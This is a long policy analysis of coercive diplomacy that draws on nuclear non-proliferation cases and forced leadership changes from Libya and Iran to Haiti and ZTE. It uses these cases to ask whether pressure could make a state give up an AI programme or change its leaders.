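The closest case to a success against a nuclear-armed rival is on Drezner's list of threats that never became sanctions. In 1990, the George H. W. Bush administration made approval of a trade agreement with the Soviet Union depend on Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to intervene militarily in Lithuania. Drezner counts this as successful coercion, but the Soviet Union only had to refrain from using force, and it stood to gain the agreement in return.

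## Can pressure make a state give up a strategic programme?

Unlike Gorbachev in 1990, a government that gives up a strategic programme loses something it has already paid for, often after telling its people that their safety depends on it. The closest precedents are demands that states give up nuclear weapons programmes. Like AI programmes, these need scarce equipment from a few suppliers, and governments value them for security and prestige. Pauly counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force over nuclear proliferation.

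Most of the disputes concern enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders linked in chains called cascades, raise that share to 3–5% for a power station or about 90% for a bomb. The other bomb material is plutonium, which engineers extract from used reactor fuel in a process called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts the material and visits the plants.

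| Case | Demand | Pressure | Offer | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant | Possible loss of American reactor finance and of the alliance | Continued alliance and civil nuclear help | Cancelled the purchase |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Stop reprocessing; later, close a research reactor | Possible loss of American nuclear supplies and support | Continued supplies and support | Promised to stop, resumed in secret, closed the reactor in 1988 |
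| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and longer-range missiles | Trade embargo, air strikes, threat of invasion | An end to the ban on its exports | Destroyed the weapons but hid parts of their history |
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants | Threat of UN sanctions; American plans for an air strike | Two power reactors, fuel oil, better relations | Kept the freeze for eight years, worked on enrichment in secret, then built bombs |
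| Libya, 1999–2003 | Give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | Sanctions and the threat of force | An end to sanctions, normal relations | Gave up the nuclear programme |
| Iran, 2015 | Limit enrichment for 10 to 15 years and accept closer inspection | Oil and banking sanctions | An end to the nuclear sanctions | Kept to the limits until 2019, a year after the United States left the deal |
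| Iran, 2025–26 | End enrichment and give up its enriched uranium | Air strikes, sanctions, naval blockade | Sanctions relief and money for reconstruction | Kept its uranium and shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

### Why dependants yield, or never start

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division from his country. When he arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, American officials warned him that he could lose finance for a power reactor and the security partnership. He cancelled the plant in January 1976. Pressure on Taiwan took longer to work. Its premier promised in 1976 to stay out of reprocessing, but its scientists later resumed work in secret, and the United States did not get their reactor closed until 1988, after a senior nuclear official defected with the evidence.

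Both governments wanted a bomb because they feared a hostile neighbour, and both relied on the United States for protection against it. Building one could have left them less safe if it lost them American support. The United States also supplied their reactors and bought their exports, so it could threaten them with serious economic harm without using force.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that most of what sanctions achieve is hard to see, because they work by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Miller finds that they have had this effect since the late 1970s, when the US Congress made the threat credible by writing sanctions against proliferators into law, but that they have failed to halt programmes already under way. Leaders who depend on the United States can foresee what they would lose,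 so most of those who still start a programme are isolated and have little to lose.

Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons, and seven of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. Those seven never start a programme. The other three start one, suffer sanctions and carry on. Sanctions then have a record of three failures in three cases, even though the threat of them stopped seven of the ten governments.

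Like any claim that deterrence worked, this one is hard to prove, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits nearly all other states not to acquire nuclear weapons, was gaining members in the same years. Still, reviewers in an International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) roundtable on Miller's later book found his case for the role of sanctions convincing. South Korea and Taiwan also fit the claim, because both started their nuclear programmes before Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible, and both gave way under pressure.

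### Libya: a surrender after four years of talks

Libya is the standard example of a hostile state that gave up a nuclear programme under pressure. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had bought the programme from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology. According to Pauly, Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. By 2002 Libya had one working cascade of nine machines and two larger ones partly built, so Qaddafi was giving up something he could not yet use.

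Sanctions had hurt Libya badly. In 2003 it produced half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. Secret talks with the United States and Britain began in May 1999. The threat of force became much more credible after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when President George W. Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Qaddafi did not. Yet Libya paid Khan for the large plant in late 2001 or early 2002, so it was expanding its programme even as the threat grew.

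The talks turned to weapons in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi suspected a trap. For months his officials denied having a nuclear programme. In October, American and British intelligence officers stopped a ship, the *BBC China*, and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They kept the seizure quiet but showed the evidence to Qaddafi's intelligence chief. Within two weeks, Libya let in a team of experts. It announced in December that it would give up the programme, and American aircraft began flying the equipment to Tennessee the next month.

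Pauly attributes Libya's decision to the way Washington and London reassured Qaddafi, though many people credit the invasion of Iraq. They kept both Israel and the most hawkish American officials out of the talks, and their silence about the ship convinced him, according to his son, that they were not looking for a pretext to attack. The order to Khan is good evidence that a credible threat was not enough. But the seizure also exposed Libya's programme and took some of its equipment, and the final announcement came six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The son also had an obvious interest in describing the decision as an act of trust rather than fear. Pressure and reassurance both increased in the last months, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

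### Iraq and North Korea: compliance that did not last or did not count

Iraq gave up more than Libya and got much less for it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council kept its embargo and demanded that Iraq destroy its weapons programmes under inspection. Iraq destroyed them, and by 1994 the IAEA had removed its last bomb-usable uranium. But Pauly shows from captured recordings that Iraqi officials admitted only what they believed their enemies already knew. American presidents said or implied that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam ruled. Saddam concluded that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he ended cooperation. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no active programme.

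The pressure on Iraq had therefore achieved its stated aim years before the war, but the states applying it did not know this. Iraq could show inspectors wrecked centrifuges but could not prove that it had no hidden ones. Its earlier lies made every denial look false, and its rulers saw nothing to gain by correcting them.

In 1994, after North Korea unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs, the Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and studied an air strike. Under the Agreed Framework that October, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, along with fuel oil and a gradual normalisation of relations. The oil often arrived late, and nobody finished the power reactors. In 2002 American officials accused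 North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, reprocessed the fuel and tested a bomb in 2006.

Jakobsen fairly calls the freeze a temporary success, but it had one lasting effect. The two larger reactors decayed during the eight years and never ran, so North Korea lost what would have been its best source of plutonium. But it had stored the fuel rods intact, and could turn them into bombs within months of leaving the deal.

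Since 2006, sanctions and summits have failed to make North Korea disarm. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly warns that pressing for disarmament can undermine deterrence, and that military signals on the peninsula should only support deterrence. A nuclear-armed government that believes its enemy intends to disarm it by force has a reason to use its weapons early.

### Iran, from limits to war

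Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran kept an enrichment programme but accepted limits on it. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and promised to hold no more than 300 kg, enriched to at most 3.67%. These limits were meant to keep it at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In return, the United States and its partners lifted their nuclear-related sanctions but kept those concerning missiles and terrorism.

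President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping within its limits, and reimposed sanctions while demanding wider concessions. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's director general said this would be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further (Associated Press, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, in Castanet).

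Two further rounds of talks ended in air strikes (Congressional Research Service, *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement*). Israel attacked in June 2025 and the United States joined. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, at the start of a longer war. *The U.S.-Iran MoU* (Lincy and Caves, 2026) lists the American aims as ending Iran's nuclear programme, destroying its missile programme and navy, changing its leadership and making the region more stable.

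In June, the two sides signed a memorandum that obtained much less (full text in Iran Watch, *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026). Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be negotiated. The United States promised to end all sanctions under a final deal and to help develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Carnegie Endowment (2026) criticised the text as vague and argued that precise deals with Iran work better, even when they are more permissive. The ceasefire broke down within about two weeks, which left little time to test the promises or the criticism.

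Even a precise text would have left the two sides disagreeing over where the uranium should go. Diluting all 440.9 kg to 3.67% with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes, nearly 30 times the 2015 limit. Iran could enrich this material again if it still had centrifuges. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump still seemed to want the diluted material shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. By November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, was refusing to send even a particle of it abroad, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

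On 1 December 2026, Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran. Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* describes an American naval blockade and continuing clashes at sea. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports, from the IAEA's November findings, that inspectors can't locate the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium.

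Experts disagree about how much the bombing achieved. In FDD Action's *Navigating the U.S.-Iran MOU* (2026), the weapons analyst David Albright judges that it effectively destroyed the centrifuge programme and lengthened Iran's path to a weapon from months to at least a year. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) maintains that the war did not destroy the nuclear programme, since Iran still has the nuclear material. Both can be right, because Albright is mostly describing the centrifuges. But his estimate of a year is close to the margin the 2015 deal was designed to provide, and that deal also let inspectors monitor what Iran did during that time.

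### Why would a target fear compliance more than defiance?

These cases share a difficulty that Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Whatever a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly identifies three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after it complies, and suggests a remedy for each.

A coercer with several demands may keep up the pressure after the target has met one of them. South Africa saw no point in giving up its bombs in the 1980s because Western governments would have kept sanctioning it over apartheid. It later dismantled them, but Pauly attributes this to the white government's unwillingness to leave them to its Black successors. A coercer can avoid this problem by tying each punishment to one demand, as the 2015 Iran deal did. Miller (2019) similarly advises governments to put non-proliferation ahead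 of other disputes with the target and to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful.

The target may also face pressure from several states, and satisfying one does not oblige the others to stop. The United States kept Israel out of the Libyan talks for this reason. In June 2026, by contrast, Israel's prime minister said that the memorandum with Iran did not bind his country.

Finally, a confession can give the coercer new grounds for punishment, or even a list of targets. The evidence from the *BBC China* helped because it showed Qaddafi that he had little left to reveal. Iran, by contrast, might expose its uranium to further strikes by telling inspectors where it is. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

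Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a coercer's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a strong state can easily make further demands once the target gives in. A reputation for restraint can offset this. The United States damaged its reputation when it left a deal that Iran was complying with, and again when it joined one attack on Iran and helped launch another while talks were under way.

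Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* offers another reason why strong states fail at coercion, which does not depend on broken promises. In his model, a coercer demands part of something the target owns, and the two fight over all of it if the target refuses. The coercer does not know how much the target would suffer in a war. A larger demand brings a larger gain if the target accepts, but the target is more likely to refuse it.

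In a simple version with invented numbers, the disputed object is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the target's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. The target accepts any demand up to 50 plus that cost. If war would cost the coercer 20, its best demand is 60, which the target refuses 25% of the time. If war would cost the coercer only 4, its best demand rises to 68 and the chance of refusal to 45%. The stronger coercer fails more often because war would hurt it less, so it risks a larger demand. Sechser also derives that a coercer who believes the target is determined will ask for less, and may therefore succeed more often.

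Sechser argues elsewhere that the target's concern for its reputation also matters. A weak state may resist a demand it could otherwise accept because it expects a larger one to follow if it gives in. Finland, for example, refused Stalin's territorial demands in 1939 and fought a war it had little chance of winning.

These explanations point to different remedies. If the target fears betrayal, the coercer has to offer better guarantees, and if the target thinks the demand is too large, the coercer has to ask for less. The Iranian record supports both, since the 2015 deal demanded less than Washington has demanded since and also separated the issues better. In a partial exception from Pauly's own account, Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 because it feared an American invasion, although nobody had offered it assurances. But it kept its enrichment programme and moved other work underground.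 A severe enough threat can apparently bring partial compliance without much trust, but it also gives the target a motive to preserve whatever it can hide.

### What did Libya's fate teach other governments?

In 2011, eight years after Qaddafi's bargain, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick that prepared the way for the attack, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for handing over his equipment. The lesson usually drawn is that a government should never give up a nuclear programme, because its enemies will then overthrow it.

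The Libyan evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Qaddafi surrendered a few working centrifuges and many crates of equipment, and nobody knows whether he could have built a bomb by 2011, or whether another state would have bombed the plant first. The 2011 intervention was a response to his attempt to crush an uprising, while the 2003 bargain concerned weapons and terrorism. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, so Qaddafi's death cannot have been its reason for building one. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, even though its leaders knew how he had died.

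Libya's case shows that a coercer's promise covers only the dispute it was made for, and may not hold in a new crisis or under a new government. That is reason enough for a dictator worried about his own survival to distrust it. It also makes the next bargain harder to reach, because a target that has seen a promise fail will want guarantees that are hard to reverse, such as money in advance.

Iran's own experience probably now matters more to it than Libya's. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked in November 2026 what an agreement would be worth if someone violated it two months later and the war resumed, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. The United States and Israel have attacked unfinished nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran but have left North Korea alone since it acquired a bomb, which seems to give other governments a reason to finish one. But North Korea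 could already devastate Seoul with artillery before its first nuclear test. Most governments have no similar threat to make while they build, so they may be attacked for pursuing a bomb before they have one to deter the attack.

### Is an AI programme harder to reverse than a nuclear one?

Disarmament is possible with enriched uranium because a country that ships it abroad no longer has it. Inspectors can weigh each container, and replacing the contents takes months or years of work with centrifuges. A company that hands over model weights can keep a copy, which is easy to hide because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Even a company that had deleted every copy would be in Iraq's position, unable to prove that nothing was left. If it had already published the weights, deleting its own copies would be pointless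 because others could still have them.

Nuclear scientists, like AI researchers, still know how to do their work after a programme is cut back, and Iran rebuilt its stockpile quickly after 2019. But they can't make a bomb without centrifuges or fissile material, just as AI researchers can't train a frontier model without chips. An AI team that still has chips and has kept its notes and data could repeat an earlier run without most of the failed experiments. In the first section's example, a large run took 96 days with 30,000 chips, so deleting a model without removing the chips might set its owner back only a few months.

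The larger obstacle is the value of what the state would give up, V in the earlier inequality. Most Libyans would not have noticed the loss of Khan's centrifuges. An AI programme helps companies write software and run factories, and scientists, hospitals and the army use it too. Giving it up would reduce the state's income as well as its security, and would turn many people at home against the government. Negotiators could try to exempt ordinary uses, as the 2015 deal let Iran keep fuel for power stations. But that deal could cap uranium enrichment at 3.67%, which inspectors can measure in a sample, whereas inspectors could not take a sample from a data centre that would show what its chips are being used for.

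A programme's civilian value can also give the coercer leverage. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that civil nuclear power does not make states more likely to seek or get a bomb, partly because it attracts monitoring and leaves them more exposed to sanctions. A country whose AI companies rely on American chips and cloud services is similarly exposed, because it could lose a whole industry by insisting on one forbidden project. This gives the United States a good deal of influence over dependent partners, but less over China, which has its own models and chip makers and already works under restrictions.

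In some ways, an AI programme should be easier to reverse than a nuclear one. A centrifuge plant big enough for a bomb a year can fit inside a mountain and uses little electricity. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Hiding it would mean hiding its power lines and waste heat as well. Chips also wear out, whereas uranium-235 keeps for hundreds of millions of years. A coercer who controlled the supply of replacement chips could therefore wait for the cluster to shrink. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and none could be replaced, 59,000 of the 100,000 would be left after five years, and they would be old models by then.

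This counter-argument is strong for the next model but much weaker for one that already exists, because running a model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training it. Eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each fit in one server and could hold the trillion-weight model with a little room to spare. A state could close its largest clusters in full view of satellites and still use its best model for cyber-attacks or weapons research. Iran is in a similar position in late 2026, with much of its enrichment plant in ruins and its most dangerous material out of sight.

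If a coercer made a Type B demand at all, it would therefore do better to ask for the closure of specific clusters than for the deletion of a model. It could check the closure and offer something in return, and the target could keep the rest of its AI industry. But if the chips stayed in the country, a closed cluster would be easier to restore than a reactor filled with concrete. A government that let the chips leave would lose its main way to punish the coercer for breaking a promise.

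## Can pressure force a change of leadership?

Few threats are severe enough to make leaders agree to step down. When the demand is for new leaders (George's Type C), the people who decide whether to comply would lose their offices, and in a dictatorship often their money, freedom or lives as well. That is a greater personal loss than closing a cluster, which deprives the government of part of its AI industry. Economic sanctions are seldom severe enough, because most of the harm falls on other people.

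### What great powers can get from weak states

*On Death Ground* (Haun 2010) examines 116 crises between 1918 and 2003 in which a great power confronted a state too weak to threaten its survival. Threats or limited force made the weak state concede in just over half of them. This is much higher than the 14% rate of lasting success in Jakobsen's cases, probably in part because Haun includes minor demands as well as major ones.

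Haun argues that many weak states resist, even when they would probably lose a war, because military superiority allows a great power to make large demands, which can threaten the target's survival. The state may lose territory or its independence. The regime may fall because its opponents at home take the concession as a sign of weakness. The leader may lose control of the regime. A target that sees any of these threats will probably resist for as long as it has the means. By this reasoning, a demand that a leader resign is among the hardest to win, but a smaller demand can be nearly as hard if the embarrassment of conceding would drive the leader from power.

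Haun is less worried than Pauly about broken promises. He finds that great powers have largely overcome the problem by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, exchanging concessions step by step, and making it easier for the target's leader to give way in public. Step-by-step exchange protects a target that can reverse its concessions if the other side cheats, for example by restarting a frozen reactor. It helps little with a Type C demand, because a dictator who has given up power cannot take it back.

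Haun argues that a great power that has decided on war may first make a demand it expects the target to refuse, so that it can justify the attack. A demand that a ruler resign would serve this purpose well.

### Haiti: two failures and a success

In September 1991, Haiti's army, under General Raoul Cédras, overthrew the country's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The United States and other countries spent three years trying to make the officers step down and let him return. Jakobsen divides the effort into three rounds.

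In the first, in 1991–92, they relied on a regional trade embargo, which was widely evaded and did not persuade the officers to give up power. In June 1993 the UN Security Council added an embargo on oil and arms. Cédras soon signed an agreement to leave by October, and the UN suspended the sanctions before he left. On 11 October an American ship carrying military trainers turned away from Port-au-Prince because an armed crowd was waiting on the dock. Eighteen American soldiers had died in Mogadishu the week before, and Haiti's officers could see that the US government did not want another fight. Cédras stayed, and the UN restored its sanctions.

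The embargo mainly hurt Haitians other than the officers, who could profit from smuggling. *Ineffective, Immoral, Politically Convenient* (Hanania 2020), which argues against most sanctions, cites a 1993 UN report that the sanctions on Haiti were killing 1,000 children a month.

The third round began in May 1994 with a tighter embargo. In July the Security Council authorised an invasion, and in September President Clinton said on television that the officers must leave or be forced out. He then sent former president Jimmy Carter, Senator Sam Nunn and General Colin Powell to negotiate. Cédras gave in when he learned that the invasion force was on its way. The agreement promised the officers an amnesty, and about 20,000 American troops landed without a fight. In October Cédras flew to Panama. The United States provided the aircraft, released the officers' frozen money and rented his houses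 from him.

The third round had a believable invasion threat and a safe exit, and the first two had neither. A change to the earlier inequality shows why a dictator may need both. In that version, a target that defies the demand keeps what it values, but a dictator who defies an invader may lose it anyway. Let q be the chance that he is removed and punished if he stays. He should leave if

**(1 − q) × V − q × K < R − p_c × K**

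Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader's office is worth 100 to him, punishment would subtract another 40 on top of losing office, and a comfortable exile is worth 20. With a safe exit, he gets the exile and has a 0.1 chance of punishment after leaving. Without one, he gets no exile and his chance of punishment is 0.9.

| Situation | q | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
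| Sanctions, safe exit | 0.1 | 86 | 16 | Stay |
| Likely invasion, no safe exit | 0.8 | −12 | −36 | Stay |
| Likely invasion, safe exit | 0.8 | −12 | 16 | Leave |

The leader leaves once the chance of forcible removal passes 60% if he has the safe exit, or 97% if he doesn't. A good offer can therefore persuade him to leave under a much less certain military threat, but the threat is still needed.

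Jakobsen doubts that coercers will often be able to arrange such "golden exiles". Promises of safe exile have also become harder to believe. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Three years later, Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. His conviction gave his victims justice, but it probably made other dictators less willing to leave.

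Haiti was also an unusually easy target. Its army had only about 7,000 soldiers, and the United States was demanding the return of Haiti's elected president, so it did not have to find a new ruler or persuade the public to accept one.

### Restraining governments and remaking them

Under President Reagan, the United States tried both to change what hostile governments did abroad and to change the governments themselves. Bruce Jentleson compared these attempts in *The Reagan Administration and Coercive Diplomacy* (1991) and found that pressure was more effective at restraining foreign policy than at remaking governments.

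In Nicaragua the administration tried both. It armed the Contra rebels against the left-wing Sandinista government, mined harbours and imposed a trade embargo. After American troops invaded Grenada in October 1983, the Sandinistas sent some Cuban advisers home and asked Salvadoran rebel leaders to leave. They could make these concessions and still govern, but they did not give up power while Reagan was in office.

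The Sandinistas lost power in an election in February 1990, after a regional peace plan and years of war and economic collapse. George and Simons reasonably called the case ambiguous, since American pressure had made voters tired of the war, but the Sandinistas had agreed to the vote expecting to win. A ruler who would refuse to resign may accept a vote he thinks he can win. This only works where voters can then remove him, which excludes most of the governments that great powers want to replace.

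Panama was a clearer failure. The Reagan administration imposed sanctions on its military ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1988, and offered to drop drug charges against him if he left. He refused, and President George H. W. Bush invaded in December 1989 to remove him. Noriega had a safer way out but apparently did not believe the United States would invade, which puts him close to the first row of the table.

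### Do sanctions bring leaders down?

Sanctions may also force out a leader who refuses to resign, if they turn voters, soldiers or rivals against him. *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (Marinov, 2005) studied many countries over many years and found that leaders under economic pressure were more likely to lose office. Marinov argues that sanctions succeed only if they have this effect, because leaders give in to stay in office.

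That reasoning explains why the same pressure works less well for a Type C demand. A president who fears losing office over sanctions can keep it by changing a trade policy. If the demand is for his resignation, conceding means losing office.

Later work found a much smaller effect. *Hazards or Hassles: The Effect of Sanctions on Leader Survival* (2015) accounts for the possibility that sanctioned leaders were already less secure than others, and concludes that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. Suppose that 15% of sanctioned leaders lose office in a year, compared with 10% of other leaders. Sanctions seem to add five percentage points to the risk, but if 14% of the sanctioned leaders would have lost office anyway, sanctions added only one. The smaller estimate is more believable because governments often impose sanctions after a coup or a disputed election, when a leader's position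 is likely to be weak already.

According to *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, an overview of the research, sanctions tend to threaten elected leaders but have no discernible effect on the stability of most autocracies. The exception is personalist dictatorships, where one ruler holds power rather than a party or an army. In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright argue that these rulers are more vulnerable because they buy support with money that often comes from abroad, such as aid or taxes on trade, and sanctions cut it off. Ruling parties and military governments can more easily raise other taxes and spend more on rewarding supporters and repressing opponents.

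Even in a dictatorship that depends on foreign income, economic collapse may not force out the leader. Hanania notes that Syria lost 75% of its output between 2010 and 2015, a period in which President Obama called on Bashar al-Assad to go and the United States and Europe imposed heavy sanctions. War caused much of that loss. Assad stayed in power for more than 13 years after Obama's call, until rebels drove him out in December 2024. The sanctions may have weakened his army by then.

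Pressure from abroad can also help a ruler at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) argues that military threats let dictators pose as defenders of the nation, treat opponents as foreign agents and distract the public from their own failures. Jakobsen adds that even unpopular leaders may gain support in a crisis. This effect is probably strongest when there is a visible enemy and weakest when people blame their own government for provoking the crisis, so the same sanctions can have opposite effects on different rulers.

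The people sanctions are meant to help often end up with less freedom. The research overview finds substantial evidence that sanctioned governments increase repression, as well as evidence of more protests and violence. Western states imposed sanctions over democracy or human rights 86 times between 1990 and 2021. In the cases that allow a comparison, the sanctioned countries became less democratic than similar countries without sanctions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was about 0.06 in the first year, roughly the gap between Norway and Britain in 2022, and about 0.08 in the second. The comparison accounts for coups, disputed elections, protests and civil conflict, but such events are hard to match exactly, so sanctions may have caused somewhat less of the decline than these figures suggest. Since the 1990s, states have moved from general embargoes to sanctions on particular officials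 and industries, but this does not seem to have removed the problem.

### Removing leaders by force

A state that captures or kills a foreign leader is using brute force, because the leader has no choice to make. The state no longer has to persuade the leader, but it still has to get a better government. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Denison, 2020), a paper opposed to such operations, cites the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke's finding that covert American operations during the Cold War replaced the leader 39% of the time and overt ones 66%. Secrecy may not explain the difference, because the United States may have chosen overt operations where it was most likely to succeed.

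Results after the removal were worse. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found that three of 28 American attempts at regime change built a lasting democracy. O'Rourke found that about 40% of covert operations were followed by a civil war within ten years. Some of those countries were already close to war, and an outside power may have intervened for that reason. But an operation that weakens the army and police also makes it easier for rebels to organise.

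Downes and O'Rourke found that replacing a foreign leader rarely improves relations with the country or reduces later conflict with it. This finding is more relevant than the effect on democracy if the coercer cares about policy rather than democracy. Downes explains in *Catastrophic Success* that the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign power and the people at home, and the two usually want different things. Hamid Karzai took power in Afghanistan with American help, but he often quarrelled with the American government and publicly sent it his "extreme anger".

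Two operations in 2026 removed leaders without replacing their governments. On 3 January, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Years of sanctions had not dislodged him, although income per person had fallen from $9,090 in 2016 to a projected $2,550 in 2019, according to Hanania, who blames Maduro's mismanagement as well as the sanctions. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and kept much of the old government. President Trump warned that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not do what he wanted, and her government began to cooperate on oil.

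The raid was brute force, but it made a later threat against other people believable. Rodríguez could keep her job by complying, an option Maduro did not have. The regime stayed in place, but the United States gained some influence over Venezuela's policy, perhaps because it had stopped demanding a change of regime.

The air strikes of 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. A council of clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. The Islamic Republic survived, signed the June memorandum, and was still refusing to send its uranium abroad in November. The United States and Israel had changed who led Iran by going to war, but had not obtained the nuclear policy they wanted.

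In Venezuela and Iran, other officials were ready to take over. They filled the top post, and the system of government survived. In a review of Downes's book, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that removing objectionable regimes was easy in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, but replacing them was hard.

### Could pressure change China's leaders?

The United States could invade Haiti, and Haun's cases include only great powers that could invade and occupy their opponents. But nobody could believably threaten to remove China's leaders by force, because China has nuclear weapons, an army of about two million and the world's second-largest economy. Its leaders therefore fall in the first row of the table, where even a safe exit is not enough to make them leave. Trying to make the threat believable would risk them using their nuclear weapons early, as with North Korea.

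Economic pressure also looks unpromising. The Chinese Communist Party has around 100 million members, runs the courts, the army and the media, and can replace officials who become a burden. Sanctions sometimes weaken personalist dictatorships, mainly because those rulers pay their supporters with foreign income. Some scholars think Xi Jinping has concentrated so much power that China now resembles such a dictatorship, but his government taxes a huge economy at home.

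The chip sales that controls could block are also small compared with China's economy. Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 0.09% of an economy of roughly $18.7 trillion. Even if losing all those chips had reduced China's output by ten times their price, the loss would have been under 1% of the economy, about half the median loss in the destabilization cases that Pape mostly attributed to force.

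No public evidence shows that the controls have weakened China's leaders. Xi won a third term as party leader in October 2022, about two weeks after the United States announced its first broad controls on AI chips. He had been preparing for it for years, so it was not a result of the controls, but they did not prevent it.

Evidence that the controls have strengthened the leadership is thin as well. In August 2023, China's Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China. State media and many internet users celebrated it as a victory over American restrictions. The episode suggests that controls can make technical progress a patriotic cause, and controls also let officials blame delays on another country. But people may celebrate a phone without thinking better of the party, and China has no free national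 elections or open opinion polls to show whether they do.

Even if the leadership changed, the new leaders would probably come from the same party and inherit the same plans. Support for AI in China does not depend on one man. The national AI strategy dates from 2017, provinces compete to attract data centres, and in 2025 the government set out to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. The army wants AI for security, local officials want it for growth, and companies want it for profit. A successor would need these groups' support and would lose some of it by cutting back AI under foreign pressure. Downes describes this problem, which would be worse if people believed that Washington had chosen the successor.

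Demanding a change of leaders could also damage other bargains. The United States has not made this a condition for lifting its chip controls. But if Chinese officials believed it was the real aim, they would have less reason to accept a limit on training runs, just as Iraq's rulers came to see little point in cooperating with inspectors.

### ZTE: how Washington replaced a company's management

The United States has forced a Chinese technology company to change its leadership. In March 2017, ZTE, a large maker of telephones and network equipment, admitted to illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. It also promised to discipline the employees involved. The Commerce Department later discovered that ZTE had paid most of them full bonuses and lied about it. In April 2018, the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

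ZTE bought processors from Qualcomm, optical parts from other American companies and the licensed version of Android from Google. Within a month of the ban, it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with Xi to get the company back into business. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, and agreed to replace its whole board and senior management within 30 days. The Commerce Department would also choose a compliance team to stay at ZTE for ten years at the company's expense. The shareholders elected a new board at the end of June, and the United States lifted the ban on 13 July.

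At ZTE, the managers had the most to lose, but the decision belonged to the shareholders and the Chinese government, who could save the company and about 75,000 jobs by replacing them. In the inequality, V was the inconvenience of finding new managers, and K was the likely collapse of the business. The managers may have felt much as Cédras did, but they did not have his power to refuse.

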